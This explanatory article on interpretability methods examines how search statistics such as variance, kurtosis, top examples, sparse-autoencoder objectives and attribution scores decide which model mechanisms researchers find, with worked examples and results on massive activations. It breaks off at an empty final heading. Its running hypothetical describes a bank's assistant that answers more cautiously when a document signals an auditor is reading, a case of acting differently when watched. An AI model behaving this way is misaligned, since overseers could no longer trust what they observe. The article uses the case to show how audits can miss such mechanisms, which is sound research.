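# How the choice of search statistic shapes which mechanisms interpretability research finds

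## What is a search statistic, and where does it enter the research?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs, what those parts represent and how they affect one another. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Engineers design the training procedure for such a model, but nobody writes down what the model learns, and it has far too many parts to examine one by one. So researchers compute a number, called a search statistic, for each candidate part and study the candidates that score well. Two teams that use different search statistics can reach different conclusions about what the same model contains.

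### Inside the network

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token is represented as a vector, a list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original vector and all updates so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and a block of neurons, units that each output one number per token, transforms the information at each position. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in many experiments, has 12 layers, about 37,000 neurons and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token.

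An activation is the value that an internal part of the network takes on a given token. A neuron's activation is its output. Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, although early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. Researchers therefore also study directions, which are lines in the space of a layer's activations. A direction's activation on a token is the projection *v · h*, where *h* is the layer's vector for that token and *v* is a vector of length one along the line. A feature, meaning a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, may lie along a direction that matches no single neuron.

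A model may also represent many more features than it has neurons. Only 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular in a space of 768 dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis is that models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which works because the features barely interfere if only a few are active on any one token. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis for large models, since neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own.

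A model has a finite number of neurons but infinitely many directions, so researchers need a method for finding promising directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit is called a latent and is a candidate feature. Many papers call the latents themselves features, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four different objects that go by that name. *DECODE* (2026), a study of automated descriptions, gives 16,384 to 262,144 as the typical number of latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used up to 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic, and had "too many features to inspect exhaustively".

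A search statistic is the number researchers use to generate, rank or filter candidates before anyone studies them. Researchers may then run careful tests, such as checking whether switching a latent off changes the model's behaviour, but only on the candidates that this first step produced.

### One invented study, from text to description

A search statistic can enter the research at four points: the text on which researchers record activations, the objective that generates candidates, the ranking that picks a few for study, and the choice of examples from which someone writes a description. To see how these connect, suppose that a bank gives its staff an assistant built on an open model, and a small team sets out to catalogue what the middle layer represents. Unknown to the team, the model contains a mechanism (a set of internal parts that together cause some behaviour) that makes the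 assistant answer more cautiously when a document indicates that an auditor will read the conversation. The feature involved is active on two in every million tokens of ordinary text.

The team begins by choosing a sample of text, and every later statistic describes the model's behaviour only on that sample. In 10 million tokens, the audit feature should be active about 20 times. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) used one million tokens from a public collection of documents, and in a sample of that size the feature should be active about twice. The team's chance of seeing the feature at all is lower than these averages suggest, because audit notices come in clumps, and the sample may hold three letters or none.

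How many latents fire depends on the text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran an SAE with 131,000 latents per layer on 10 million tokens of web text, cut into stretches of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of a layer's latents never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. When they ran the same SAE on stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in its training, the share that never fired fell to 5%. With text closer to the training data, it fell to 1%, even in short stretches. For the bank's team, how the text is cut matters as much as where it comes from, since a feature that depends on a notice at the top of a long file cannot fire on a stretch that begins halfway down.

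An SAE's training objective, which balances accurate reconstruction of the activations against keeping few latents active, is already a search statistic because it determines which directions become candidates. A latent for audit notices would reduce the reconstruction error on two tokens in a million, while using that latent for a common phrase would reduce it on thousands. Templeton and colleagues also counted "dead" latents, which did not activate over 10 million tokens, and found that they made up roughly 2% of their one-million-latent dictionary and 65% of their 34-million-latent one. Most of these are probably wasted capacity, but the count alone does not distinguish a useless latent from one whose subject comes up once in fifty million tokens.

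Suppose the team's dictionary, the full set of learned directions, happens to include a latent for audit notices. The team still has 100,000 latents and time to read only a few hundred, so it needs a ranking or a filter. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a study of SAEs trained on medical text, used an ordinary filter. It drew on 49 million tokens, kept only latents with at least 250 examples, and evaluated at most 1,000 of them. These limits are sensible, since a description based on a handful of examples is hard to test. But a feature active on two tokens in a million would supply at most 98 examples there, so the filter would remove it before any human or model had looked at it.

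Other teams rank by effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) took the 100 latents whose removal did the most damage to the model's predictions and added 100 randomly chosen active latents as a control, which gives a limited view of what the ranking left out. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies emotion in a model that handles images and text, ranked neurons by four statistics and combined the ranks, on the view that disagreement among the four is informative. A neuron missing from one statistic's pool receives the worst possible rank for that statistic. This guards against flukes but also lowers the combined rank of a neuron that only one statistic can detect.

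Templeton and colleagues mainly wrote prompts about a concept and looked at which latents were most active on them. They often kept only the latents that were active on a whole set of such prompts and inactive on a contrasting set. This method would find the audit latent in an afternoon if someone on the team had thought to write prompts about auditors.

Researchers also use a score to choose between finished explanations, so a better search method does not help if the score then ranks the better explanation lower. They often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a graph of internal parts and the connections between them, and judge it by its faithfulness: how well it preserves the model's output when they replace the signals outside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size from four automated search methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs,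 the circuit with the better score reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts. These reversals arise partly because close probabilities do not guarantee matching answers. But restoring some of the original signals around the circuits corrected 96 of 100 selected persistent reversals, so replacing those signals also contributed to the wrong rankings.

Last, someone has to describe what each latent represents without reading every token on which it was active. Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the 20 inputs that activated each latent most strongly. *FADE* (2025) drew its examples from the top 0.001% of the dataset. Paulo and colleagues asked a language model to write a description from 40 short excerpts. When the excerpts came only from the strongest activations, the descriptions were clear but did not fit the weaker ones. The description of the audit latent could be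 wrong for a different reason. Its 20 activations may all come from three letters by one regulator, in which case the describing model could reasonably write "letterhead of a financial regulator". *DECODE* has a category, "Missed Context", for descriptions that omit a shared topic, domain or tone. The label then goes into the catalogue that people search, so a colleague who later looks for "being monitored" gets no result.

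### Five families of statistic

Most search statistics belong to one of five families, and each rests on a different idea of what an important part looks like.

Variance measures how widely activations spread along a direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the previous ones. Researchers who keep only the first few directions assume that the model's main computation uses the directions along which its activations vary most.

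Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare, extreme values. Liu and Han explain that it is used because many interpretable directions respond selectively to certain tokens, and values along a selective direction should look less like a bell curve than values along a random one. Their method, independent component analysis (ICA), searches for such directions using a measure of non-normality that is less sensitive to extreme values than kurtosis.

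Top-activating examples are the inputs on which a neuron or latent reaches its highest values. Researchers use them to decide what the neuron or latent represents, and sometimes whether it deserves study. In doing so, they assume that the inputs with the strongest response are also the clearest examples of what it represents.

SAEs are trained with a sparsity penalty on the number or size of their active latents, or with a cap on how many can be active. A latent is a good candidate if it helps reconstruct the activations and is inactive on most tokens. This criterion assumes that the model itself uses only a few features at a time.

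Attribution scores treat a part of the model as important to the extent that altering it would change the output, and they estimate the size of that change. The direct way to measure the change is to remove the part's activation (ablation) or replace it with the part's activation from another input (patching), but both require a new run of the model for every part tested. Attribution scores are usually computed from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all parts at once.

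Variance, kurtosis, top examples and the usual sparsity penalties all measure activity, and are computed from recorded activations without reference to the model's output. Only attribution measures effect on the output. Templeton and colleagues show how much the two can differ, using a prompt in which Claude 3 Sonnet completes a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effect, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. The latent for California, a necessary step in reaching "Sacramento", ranked 97th by activity. This is a single prompt, which Templeton and colleagues call "somewhat cherry-picked", but the reason for the gap is general. *Implementational Mode*, a methodological guide, points out that a part can be highly active and have no influence because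 later parts cancel its output.

How much this counts against measures of activity is disputed. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that methods confined to a layer's activations tend to find features of the activations, which may reflect patterns in the data that the model never uses. A commenter replied that the activations contain all the information the model needs for its prediction, which makes them a good place to start. Both points can be right. Activity is easy to measure over millions of tokens and does not require the researcher to name an output in advance, whereas an attribution score requires choosing which component's effect to measure, and on which output.

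### Missed mechanisms and artefacts

A search can rank something highly that isn't a mechanism of the model (an artefact), or fail to find a mechanism that is there (a miss). Researchers have given much more attention to artefacts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and used the standard analysis of the time to find regions "predictive" of social emotions. Similarly, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

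Less obviously, a search can miss neurons even when the ones it selects predict well. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) warns that a small set of neurons can be highly predictive without being the only such set. When two neurons carry overlapping information, a sparsity penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample may reverse the choice. The published neuron then looks like the location of the mechanism, although the search has missed the other neuron.

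Other researchers can at least check whether a published latent is an artefact. They can repeat the test on a random network or on new text, and report that it fails. Statistical methods can also limit the number of artefacts. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) tests each latent against a synthetic decoy, which lets researchers say that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". Strictly, such guarantees hold on average over repeated analyses.

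Researchers cannot say how many mechanisms a search misses. To compute its recall, the share of the mechanisms present that it finds, they would need to know how many are present, and nobody knows that for a working language model. Some results hint that something is missing. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which left up to 35% unexplained. But nobody can tell from the size of that remainder whether it holds noise or a mechanism.

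The bank's team could have missed the audit mechanism because the sample had no audit notices, the dictionary had no room for them, the team required at least 250 examples, or the label was about letterheads. In each case, the published catalogue would lack an entry for the mechanism, as it would if the assistant had never learned to detect auditors.

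## How do the common statistics rank a rare mechanism and a switch?

A small numerical example shows how much a mechanism's rank depends on the statistic. Suppose a mechanism adds a fixed amount, *a* = 10, along one direction on a share *p* of tokens and nothing on the rest. All other activity along that direction is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Noise alone would reach 10 only about once in 10²³ tokens, so anyone who knew the direction could easily tell when the mechanism was active.

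We compare three versions of a mechanism that differ only in how often it is active: a switch that is on for half of all tokens (*p* = 0.5), a mechanism active on one token in a hundred (*p* = 0.01), and a rare one active on one in 100,000 (*p* = 0.00001). The bank's audit feature, at two in a million, would be rarer still. Frequent mechanisms occur in real models. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found 21 latents in a model's final layer that were active on more than 10% of tokens and raised or lowered the probability of words starting with a particular letter. Latents that are almost always on are unusual. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that typically 0.02% to 0.04% of an SAE's latents fire on more than 90% of tokens, though in one SAE the share reached 10.18%.

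### Variance, kurtosis and the bimodality coefficient

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The mechanism's mean contribution is *pa*, so it lies *a(1 − p)* above the mean when active and *pa* below it otherwise. Its variance is therefore *s = p(1 − p)a²*. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total is *1 + s*.

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and excess kurtosis how heavy its tails are. They use the third and fourth powers of the distance from the mean, divided by the matching power of the standard deviation so that units drop out. Normal noise is symmetrical and has no excess kurtosis, so the numerators come from the mechanism alone, while the noise still enlarges the denominators:

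- skewness = *a³p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) / (s + 1)^1.5*
- excess kurtosis = *(1/(p(1 − p)) − 6) × (s/(s + 1))²*

In the second formula, the first factor is the excess kurtosis the mechanism would have without noise, and the second factor is the square of the mechanism's share of the total variance.

The bimodality coefficient combines skewness and kurtosis to try to detect distributions with two clusters. For large samples it is *(skewness² + 1) / (excess kurtosis + 3)*. Researchers usually take a value above 5/9, or about 0.555, as a sign of two clusters, because a uniform distribution scores exactly 5/9.

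| | Switch (*p* = 0.5) | 1% mechanism (*p* = 0.01) | Rare mechanism (*p* = 0.00001) | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 26 | 1.99 | 1.001 | 1 |
| Skewness | 0 | 3.46 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Excess kurtosis | −1.85 | 23.5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

*Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) gives the formula −gap⁴ / (8 × variance²) for two equally common clusters. This formula also gives −1.85 for the switch.

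A team that ranked directions by variance would study the switch first. Ranking by highest kurtosis would put the 1% mechanism first and the switch last, below pure noise. Only the switch would pass the bimodality coefficient's threshold, although all three distributions have two clearly separate peaks. The rare mechanism does not rank first on any of these measures, and its bimodality coefficient is slightly lower than that of a direction with no mechanism.

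### Why kurtosis favours the moderately rare

Without noise, the three excess kurtosis values would be −2, 95 and 99,995. For rare mechanisms, excess kurtosis grows roughly as *1/p*, so it looks like a natural tool for finding them.

Noise changes this because a rarer mechanism also supplies less of the variance. For small *p*, excess kurtosis is close to *pa⁴/(1 + pa²)²*. This peaks at *a²/4* when *p = 1/a²*, where the mechanism and the noise contribute equal variance. With *a* = 10, the peak is 25 at a share of 1%. The exact formula gives 23.6 at 0.9%, so the 1% mechanism in the table has nearly the best possible share. Well below the peak, excess kurtosis is about *pa⁴*, so it falls in proportion to *p*, but a larger effect can make up for rarity. The rare mechanism would have the same excess kurtosis as the 1% one if its effect were about 39 instead of 10.

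Researchers use kurtosis to judge which neurons are worth attention. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared copies of a model trained from different random starting points. They found that neurons that recur across the copies tend to have high skewness, high kurtosis and low activation frequency, as expected of neurons with a single meaning. The other neurons usually had a skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, the value for a normal distribution on their scale. The rare mechanism would have a skewness of 0.01 and a kurtosis of 3.10, so it would look like one of these other neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses excess kurtosis to measure selectivity in both language and image models. *CRANE* (2026) applies kurtosis to scores of each neuron's relevance to a language and keeps the neurons above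 a fixed threshold.

A direction can rank low and still carry a detectable signal. In a million tokens of normal noise, the sampling error of excess kurtosis is about √(24/1,000,000), or 0.005, so a value of 0.10 would stand out clearly in a statistical test. (The extra 0.001 of variance would not, since the sampling error of the variance is 0.0014.) But a ranking compares directions with one another. Among the components from independent component analysis that Liu and Han labelled, one that responds to repeated section headings has an excess kurtosis of 23, and one for the word "after" has 298, so a direction with 0.10 would rank far down such a list.

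Kurtosis also misses some common mechanisms. The first factor in the formula is zero when *p(1 − p)* = 1/6, which happens at shares of about 0.211 and 0.789. A mechanism active on 21.1% of tokens therefore has the same kurtosis as pure noise, however strong it is. Statisticians face the same problem when they look for the line that best separates two groups of data. According to *The use of a common location measure in the invariant coordinate selection* (2015), Peña and Prieto showed in 2001 that minimising kurtosis finds this line when each group holds more than about 21% of the data. For smaller groups, one has to maximise it instead. *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (2021) proposes squaring the excess kurtosis, which removes the need to know the shares in advance. In the worked example, the switch would then score 3.4, above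 pure noise, but the 1% mechanism would score 553 and the rare one 0.01.

Squaring does not help at or near the blind spot. In simulations with 500 to 16,000 observations, *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) found that a kurtosis search did badly when the smaller group held 20% of the data. Adding skewness helps, as *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components* (2016) argues, because the skewness of such a mixture is zero only for an even split. At a share of 21.1%, the example mechanism has a skewness of 1.30 and a bimodality coefficient of 0.89, which is higher than the switch's.

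Cancer researchers have had the same problem when looking for genes or proteins that divide patients into two groups. Hellwig, Hengstler and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions*, warned that kurtosis is close to zero for an 80–20 split, so that "biologically interesting genes might be missed". Jiang, Bikiel and colleagues (2026), in *Bimodality in pan-cancer proteomics reveals new opportunities for biomarker discovery*, dropped kurtosis for this reason. One of their two replacements was the bimodality index, which multiplies the distance between the groups, in standard deviations, by √(*p(1 − p)*). In the worked example this equals √*s*, so it ranks mechanisms in the same order as variance. The index solves the problem at 21.1%, where it is 4.1, but the 1% mechanism scores 0.99, just below the usual cut-off of 1.1, and the rare one scores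 0.03.

### Faults of the bimodality coefficient

A mechanism that takes only two values has a bimodality coefficient of exactly 1 without noise, however rare it is. With the noise in the example, the coefficient falls below the threshold when the share is under about 1.3%.

The coefficient also gives false positives. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) showed that a strongly lopsided distribution with a single peak can pass the threshold, because skewness raises the coefficient. In their illustration, such a distribution scored higher than a very similar one with two peaks. The square of a normal variable also passes, with a coefficient of 0.6, although its only peak is at zero. This matters for neural networks, where many units are near zero most of the time and occasionally large. The coefficient has no proper significance test, because nobody can derive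 how it should vary by chance.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses the threshold to choose a statistical test for each set of data. A study of eye movements, *A Unified Comparison of Stimulus-Driven, Endogenous Mandatory and 'Free Choice' Saccades*, gives some evidence of how much the threshold can miss. Comparing the fits of one-peaked and two-peaked curves pointed to two peaks in 117 of 180 sets of reaction times. The coefficient exceeded 0.555 in 45 sets, and kurtosis was low enough to suggest two peaks in 44, but only nine sets met both criteria.

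Pfister and colleagues recommend using the coefficient together with the dip test, which measures how far the data are from the closest one-peaked distribution. Adding the dip test would help with the 1% mechanism but not with the rare one. A mechanism active on a share *p* of tokens can shift the cumulative distribution by at most *p*. For the rare mechanism, *p* is 0.00001, while chance alone shifts the distribution by about 0.001 in a sample of a million tokens.

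### Reconstruction, top examples and causal effects

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) ranks mechanisms by how much squared error a latent for each could remove. Without a latent for the mechanism, the reconstruction has a squared error of *a²* on a share *p* of tokens, so adding one reduces the average error by about *pa²*, which is 50 for the switch, 1 for the 1% mechanism and 0.001 for the rare one. (Most SAEs also have a constant term, which could remove half of the switch's 50 by predicting the mean.) A penalty on activity does not change the order, because a latent incurs it only when active.

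Top-activating examples work differently because they are selected token by token. In a million tokens, the largest noise value is about 5, so the rare mechanism's ten or so activations, all close to 10, would fill the top places. Hellwig and colleagues obtained a striking result with a statistic that adds up all outlying values, but they had only 194 patients. In a million tokens, noise alone would add about 50,000 to such a sum, and the rare mechanism about 100.

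To use top examples, however, a researcher must already have the direction, and the text must contain an instance. If a mechanism is active on a fraction *p* of tokens, a sample of *n* tokens contains *np* activations on average. If the activations occur independently, the chance that the sample contains none is about *e* to the power −*np*. For a mechanism active on one token in 10 million, that chance is 90% with a million tokens and 37% with 10 million. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens to decide which latents were dead, so they would have had about a one in three chance of counting a working latent this rare as dead. A researcher would need about 30 million tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one activation.

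These figures are optimistic because activations can come in clumps, as the audit notices did. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) describes a latent that fired at more than 50 positions in one stretch of text and at none in another. If the rare mechanism fired 50 times in each passage where it occurred, the expected ten activations per million tokens would come from an average of 0.2 passages per million tokens. The chance of seeing no activations in a million tokens would then rise from almost zero to 82%.

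Researchers often also filter latents by how often they are active. Barez and colleagues give 0.01% as an example of a rate below which a latent may count as dead, though they add that the threshold should depend on the case. The rare mechanism is active a tenth as often, at 0.001%. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) excluded latents active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens, to avoid ones that were practically always on or always off. These limits would exclude the switch, keep the 1% mechanism and place the rare one exactly at the lower limit.

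Even when the direction is right, a fixed collection of text may hold no good example of the concept. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) took directions for 334 known concepts and searched 10 million tokens for the eight passages that best matched each one. A language model shown these passages picked the right concept from ten options 61.4% of the time, compared with 95.8% when it was shown passages that another model had written to match the direction. The wrong picks were therefore often due to the searched text rather than the direction.

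A mechanism's measured causal effect depends most on the choice of prompts. Suppose removing any of the three mechanisms changes some measure of the model's output by 2 when that mechanism is active and has no effect otherwise. Averaged over ordinary text, the effect is 1 for the switch, 0.02 for the 1% mechanism and 0.00002 for the rare one. On prompts that trigger the mechanism, it is 2 for all three. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built extreme cases of this kind by training small add-ons to a model to produce certain words after a secret three-digit code. The add-ons fired on 95.3% of new prompts with the right code and on 0.1% of prompts with other codes. As with the audit latent, a test would reveal such a mechanism only if someone thought to try the right prompts.

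### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes the researcher measures along exactly the right direction. In a space of 768 dimensions, the effect along a randomly chosen direction would typically be 10/√768, or about 0.36, instead of 10. If the noise were the same in every direction, the 1% mechanism's excess kurtosis would drop from 23.5 to about 0.0002. A search that adjusts a direction step by step to increase kurtosis therefore has almost no signal to guide it until the direction is already fairly close to the right one.

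The example also gives the mechanism's effect a fixed size, which may understate the rare mechanism's kurtosis. If its effect varied from token to token, following an exponential distribution with the same mean of 10, its excess kurtosis would be about 2.4 instead of 0.10, because kurtosis gives the few largest values so much weight. That is still about a tenth of the 1% mechanism's score in the table.

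Finally, real noise is neither independent of the mechanism nor normally distributed. A mechanism that responds to auditors is active in formal financial documents, along with many related features whose contributions may overlap with its own. Language models also produce a few tokens with enormous activations. A single value of 100 among a million tokens of normal noise gives a direction an excess kurtosis of about 98, four times that of the 1% mechanism. Liu and Han reduce the influence of such tokens by scaling every activation vector to length one before they search.

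## Does the largest variance mark the most important computation?

Ranking by variance assumes that the strongest signals matter most to the model, which is only sometimes true. A small network can rely equally on two features even when one has ten times the variance of the other. In many language models, a single direction holds more than 90% of the variance but carries almost no information about the text.

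### Principal components and variance explained

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions called principal components, the first of which is PC1. It subtracts the average activation vector before measuring variance. The variances along all the components add up to the total variance, so each component "explains" a share of it. If there are three components, with variances of 90, 8 and 2, the first explains 90% of the variance and the first two together explain 98%.

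Researchers use "variance explained" in two other ways. For a feature, it means the share of the variation in the activations that one can predict from the feature's value. For an SAE, it means the share that the SAE's reconstruction reproduces.

None of these figures depends on what later layers do with the activations. Suppose a model's output equals 0.1 times the value along the first component above plus 3 times the value along the third. The first component contributes 0.1² × 90 = 0.9 to the variance of the output, and the third contributes 3² × 2 = 18. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, expresses the importance of a direction as its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, whereas PCA measures only the variance.

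### An easy feature and a hard one

Testing whether variance tracks importance requires a network whose computation is already known. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which no weighted sum of the inputs can determine. The networks learned to output both features perfectly on new lists.

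*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, which feeds both outputs, while the hard feature explained only around 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, but did not visibly separate the values of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's output for the easy feature was still perfectly accurate, but its output for the hard feature was no better than chance until they kept at least four. In networks trained on additional easy features, the hard feature appeared in even later components.

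The hard feature was no less influential despite its small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about either feature, without changing its answer about the other, by pushing the activations along that feature's direction. The hard feature needed a smaller push. In Salfati's terms, the network's high sensitivity to the hard feature made up for its low variance.

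One cause of the gap is that the network learns the easy feature first, and features learned earlier take up more variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more variance.

Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the rarer features receive fewer training updates and so are learned later. Some of this gap would exist even if the features had the same effect size *a*, because the formula *p(1 − p)a²* from the worked example gives a variance of 0.25*a²* at 50% and 0.09*a²* at 10%.

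The last cause is that a network can compute the same nonlinear feature in several ways, which produce different activations. Take "exactly one of X and Y is true". A network can check that at least one is true and that they are not both true, or it can check separately for "X without Y" and "Y without X". These intermediate steps add variance that the final answer does not explain. To include this variance, the researchers measured how much all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs explained together. This alone left a large gap, but the gap vanished when they also trained the hard feature first.

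One exception to the pattern was the ResNet, a type of image network, which represented shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, although it learned colour first. All the networks were far smaller than a commercial language model, so while these experiments show that variance does not always match importance, they do not show how often the two differ in larger models.

The same bias affects representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems by checking whether they treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. By this measure, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy features. Neuroscientists use this method to compare AI models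 with brains, and a high similarity score might mean only that both represent the same easy features.

Lampinen and colleagues concede that the easy features are real and cause the network's behaviour. The two networks look similar because they share a computation. PCA's findings in these experiments are therefore correct but incomplete, and they warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a whole field studies whatever gives a strong signal. Ignoring variance would not solve the problem, because many directions contain only noise. Because this network has two outputs, all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer must be irrelevant to what it does.

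Checking that a simplified model still behaves correctly on familiar data is also not enough to show that the discarded components are unimportant. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified language models with PCA and similar tools. The simplified versions matched the originals more closely on familiar kinds of input than on new kinds. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this may be because the new inputs require complex features, which lie in the discarded components.

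### Massive activations

Another problem in large language models is that a few coordinates of the residual stream take values thousands of times larger than normal on a few tokens, usually including the first one in a text. These massive activations are nearly the same whatever the text is about. They help create attention sinks, which are tokens that attention heads focus on even though they have little meaning. A head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so attending to it roughly switches the head off.

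Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that a single direction must dominate a text's activations if one token's activation is large enough. Suppose the first token of a 128-token text has an activation vector of length 1,000 and the others each have length 1. The first token's squared length is 1,000,000 and the others' add up to 127, so its direction holds at least 99.98% of the total squared length. The result is similar for variance. With *p* = 1/128 and *a* = 1,000, the formula *p(1 − p)a²* gives about 7,750, compared with about 1 for everything else combined. A signal on fewer than 1% of tokens can therefore top a variance ranking if it is large enough.

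The researchers also confirmed the cause by experiment in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. When they removed the part of the first layer's update that produces the massive activation on the first token, the dominant direction and the attention sinks both disappeared.

### A high score that hides a large error

Delisle and Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what this does to SAEs. They trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, using several random seeds per model. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained.

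Both figures are correct, and a short derivation connects them. Let *w* be PC1's share of the variance, *U₁* the unexplained fraction of the variance along PC1, and *U₂* the unexplained fraction of the rest. PC1 is perpendicular to everything else, so the squared errors add:

*U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂*

The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so *U₁*, the error on PC1, is close to zero. The error outside PC1 is then *U₂ ≈ U / (1 − w)*, where *U* is the reported error and *w* is PC1's share of the variance. For Qwen, *w* is 0.99888, so a reported error of 0.037% corresponds to an error of 33% outside PC1, about 890 times larger. A dictionary that reconstructed only PC1 would explain 99.89% of the variance.

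| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Top 50 latents that recur | Same, with PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 92% | 94.5% |

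The reported error of the SAEs for Gemma, a family of open models from Google, is closer to their true error, but these SAEs are not unusually accurate outside PC1.

### Why the most important latents fail to recur

Ranking latents by causal effect may not avoid this problem. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one damaged the model's predictions. They then looked for the top 50 in SAEs from other training runs, counting a latent as found if one in the other SAE pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Since the model and the text were the same, one would expect the most important latents to recur most reliably.

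In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In the five worst-affected models, the average ranged from 43.5 to 48. The effect is concentrated at the top of the ranking, which is the part researchers usually study. Among GPT-2's top 150 latents, the recurrence rate was roughly the average for the whole dictionary.

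This happens because an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many equally good ways. It can use one latent that points along PC1, or two that tilt away from it in opposite directions, so that their sideways parts cancel. The tilt can be towards any perpendicular direction, so there are infinitely many exact solutions, and each training run reaches a different one. These SAEs had a cap of 64 active latents per token but no penalty on the size of their activations, so nothing in the training favoured the single latent.

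Delisle and Tan call the tilted latents "tiles" because together they cover PC1. They found 38 to 106 tiles in each model, about 1% of the latents in use.

Removing one tile does damage because the sideways parts of the remaining latents no longer cancel. Suppose that two latents tilt 80 degrees away from PC1 in opposite directions and together rebuild a value of *a* along it. Each needs an activation of about 2.9*a*, because only about 17% of it lies along PC1. Removing both loses the PC1 signal, a squared error of *a²*, but removing only one causes a squared error of about 8.3*a²*, nearly all of it perpendicular to PC1, where the original signal had no component.

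To check that this happens in practice, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top-50 latent and left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. The high ranks of these latents therefore mostly reflect how one SAE happened to divide up PC1, and are weak evidence of separate mechanisms in the model.

PC1, the direction of largest variance, does matter to the model. Replacing its value on every token with the overall average raised Qwen's prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4. But PC1 holds very little information about the text. On GPT-2, simple classifiers for topic, sentiment and emotion averaged about 38% accuracy with PC1 alone and 80% with the full activations, and removing PC1 did not change the 80%. In Llama-3.1-8B, giving each token the average PC1 value for its position in the text restored the model's normal loss, so PC1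 was essentially a marker of position.

### What removing the component changes

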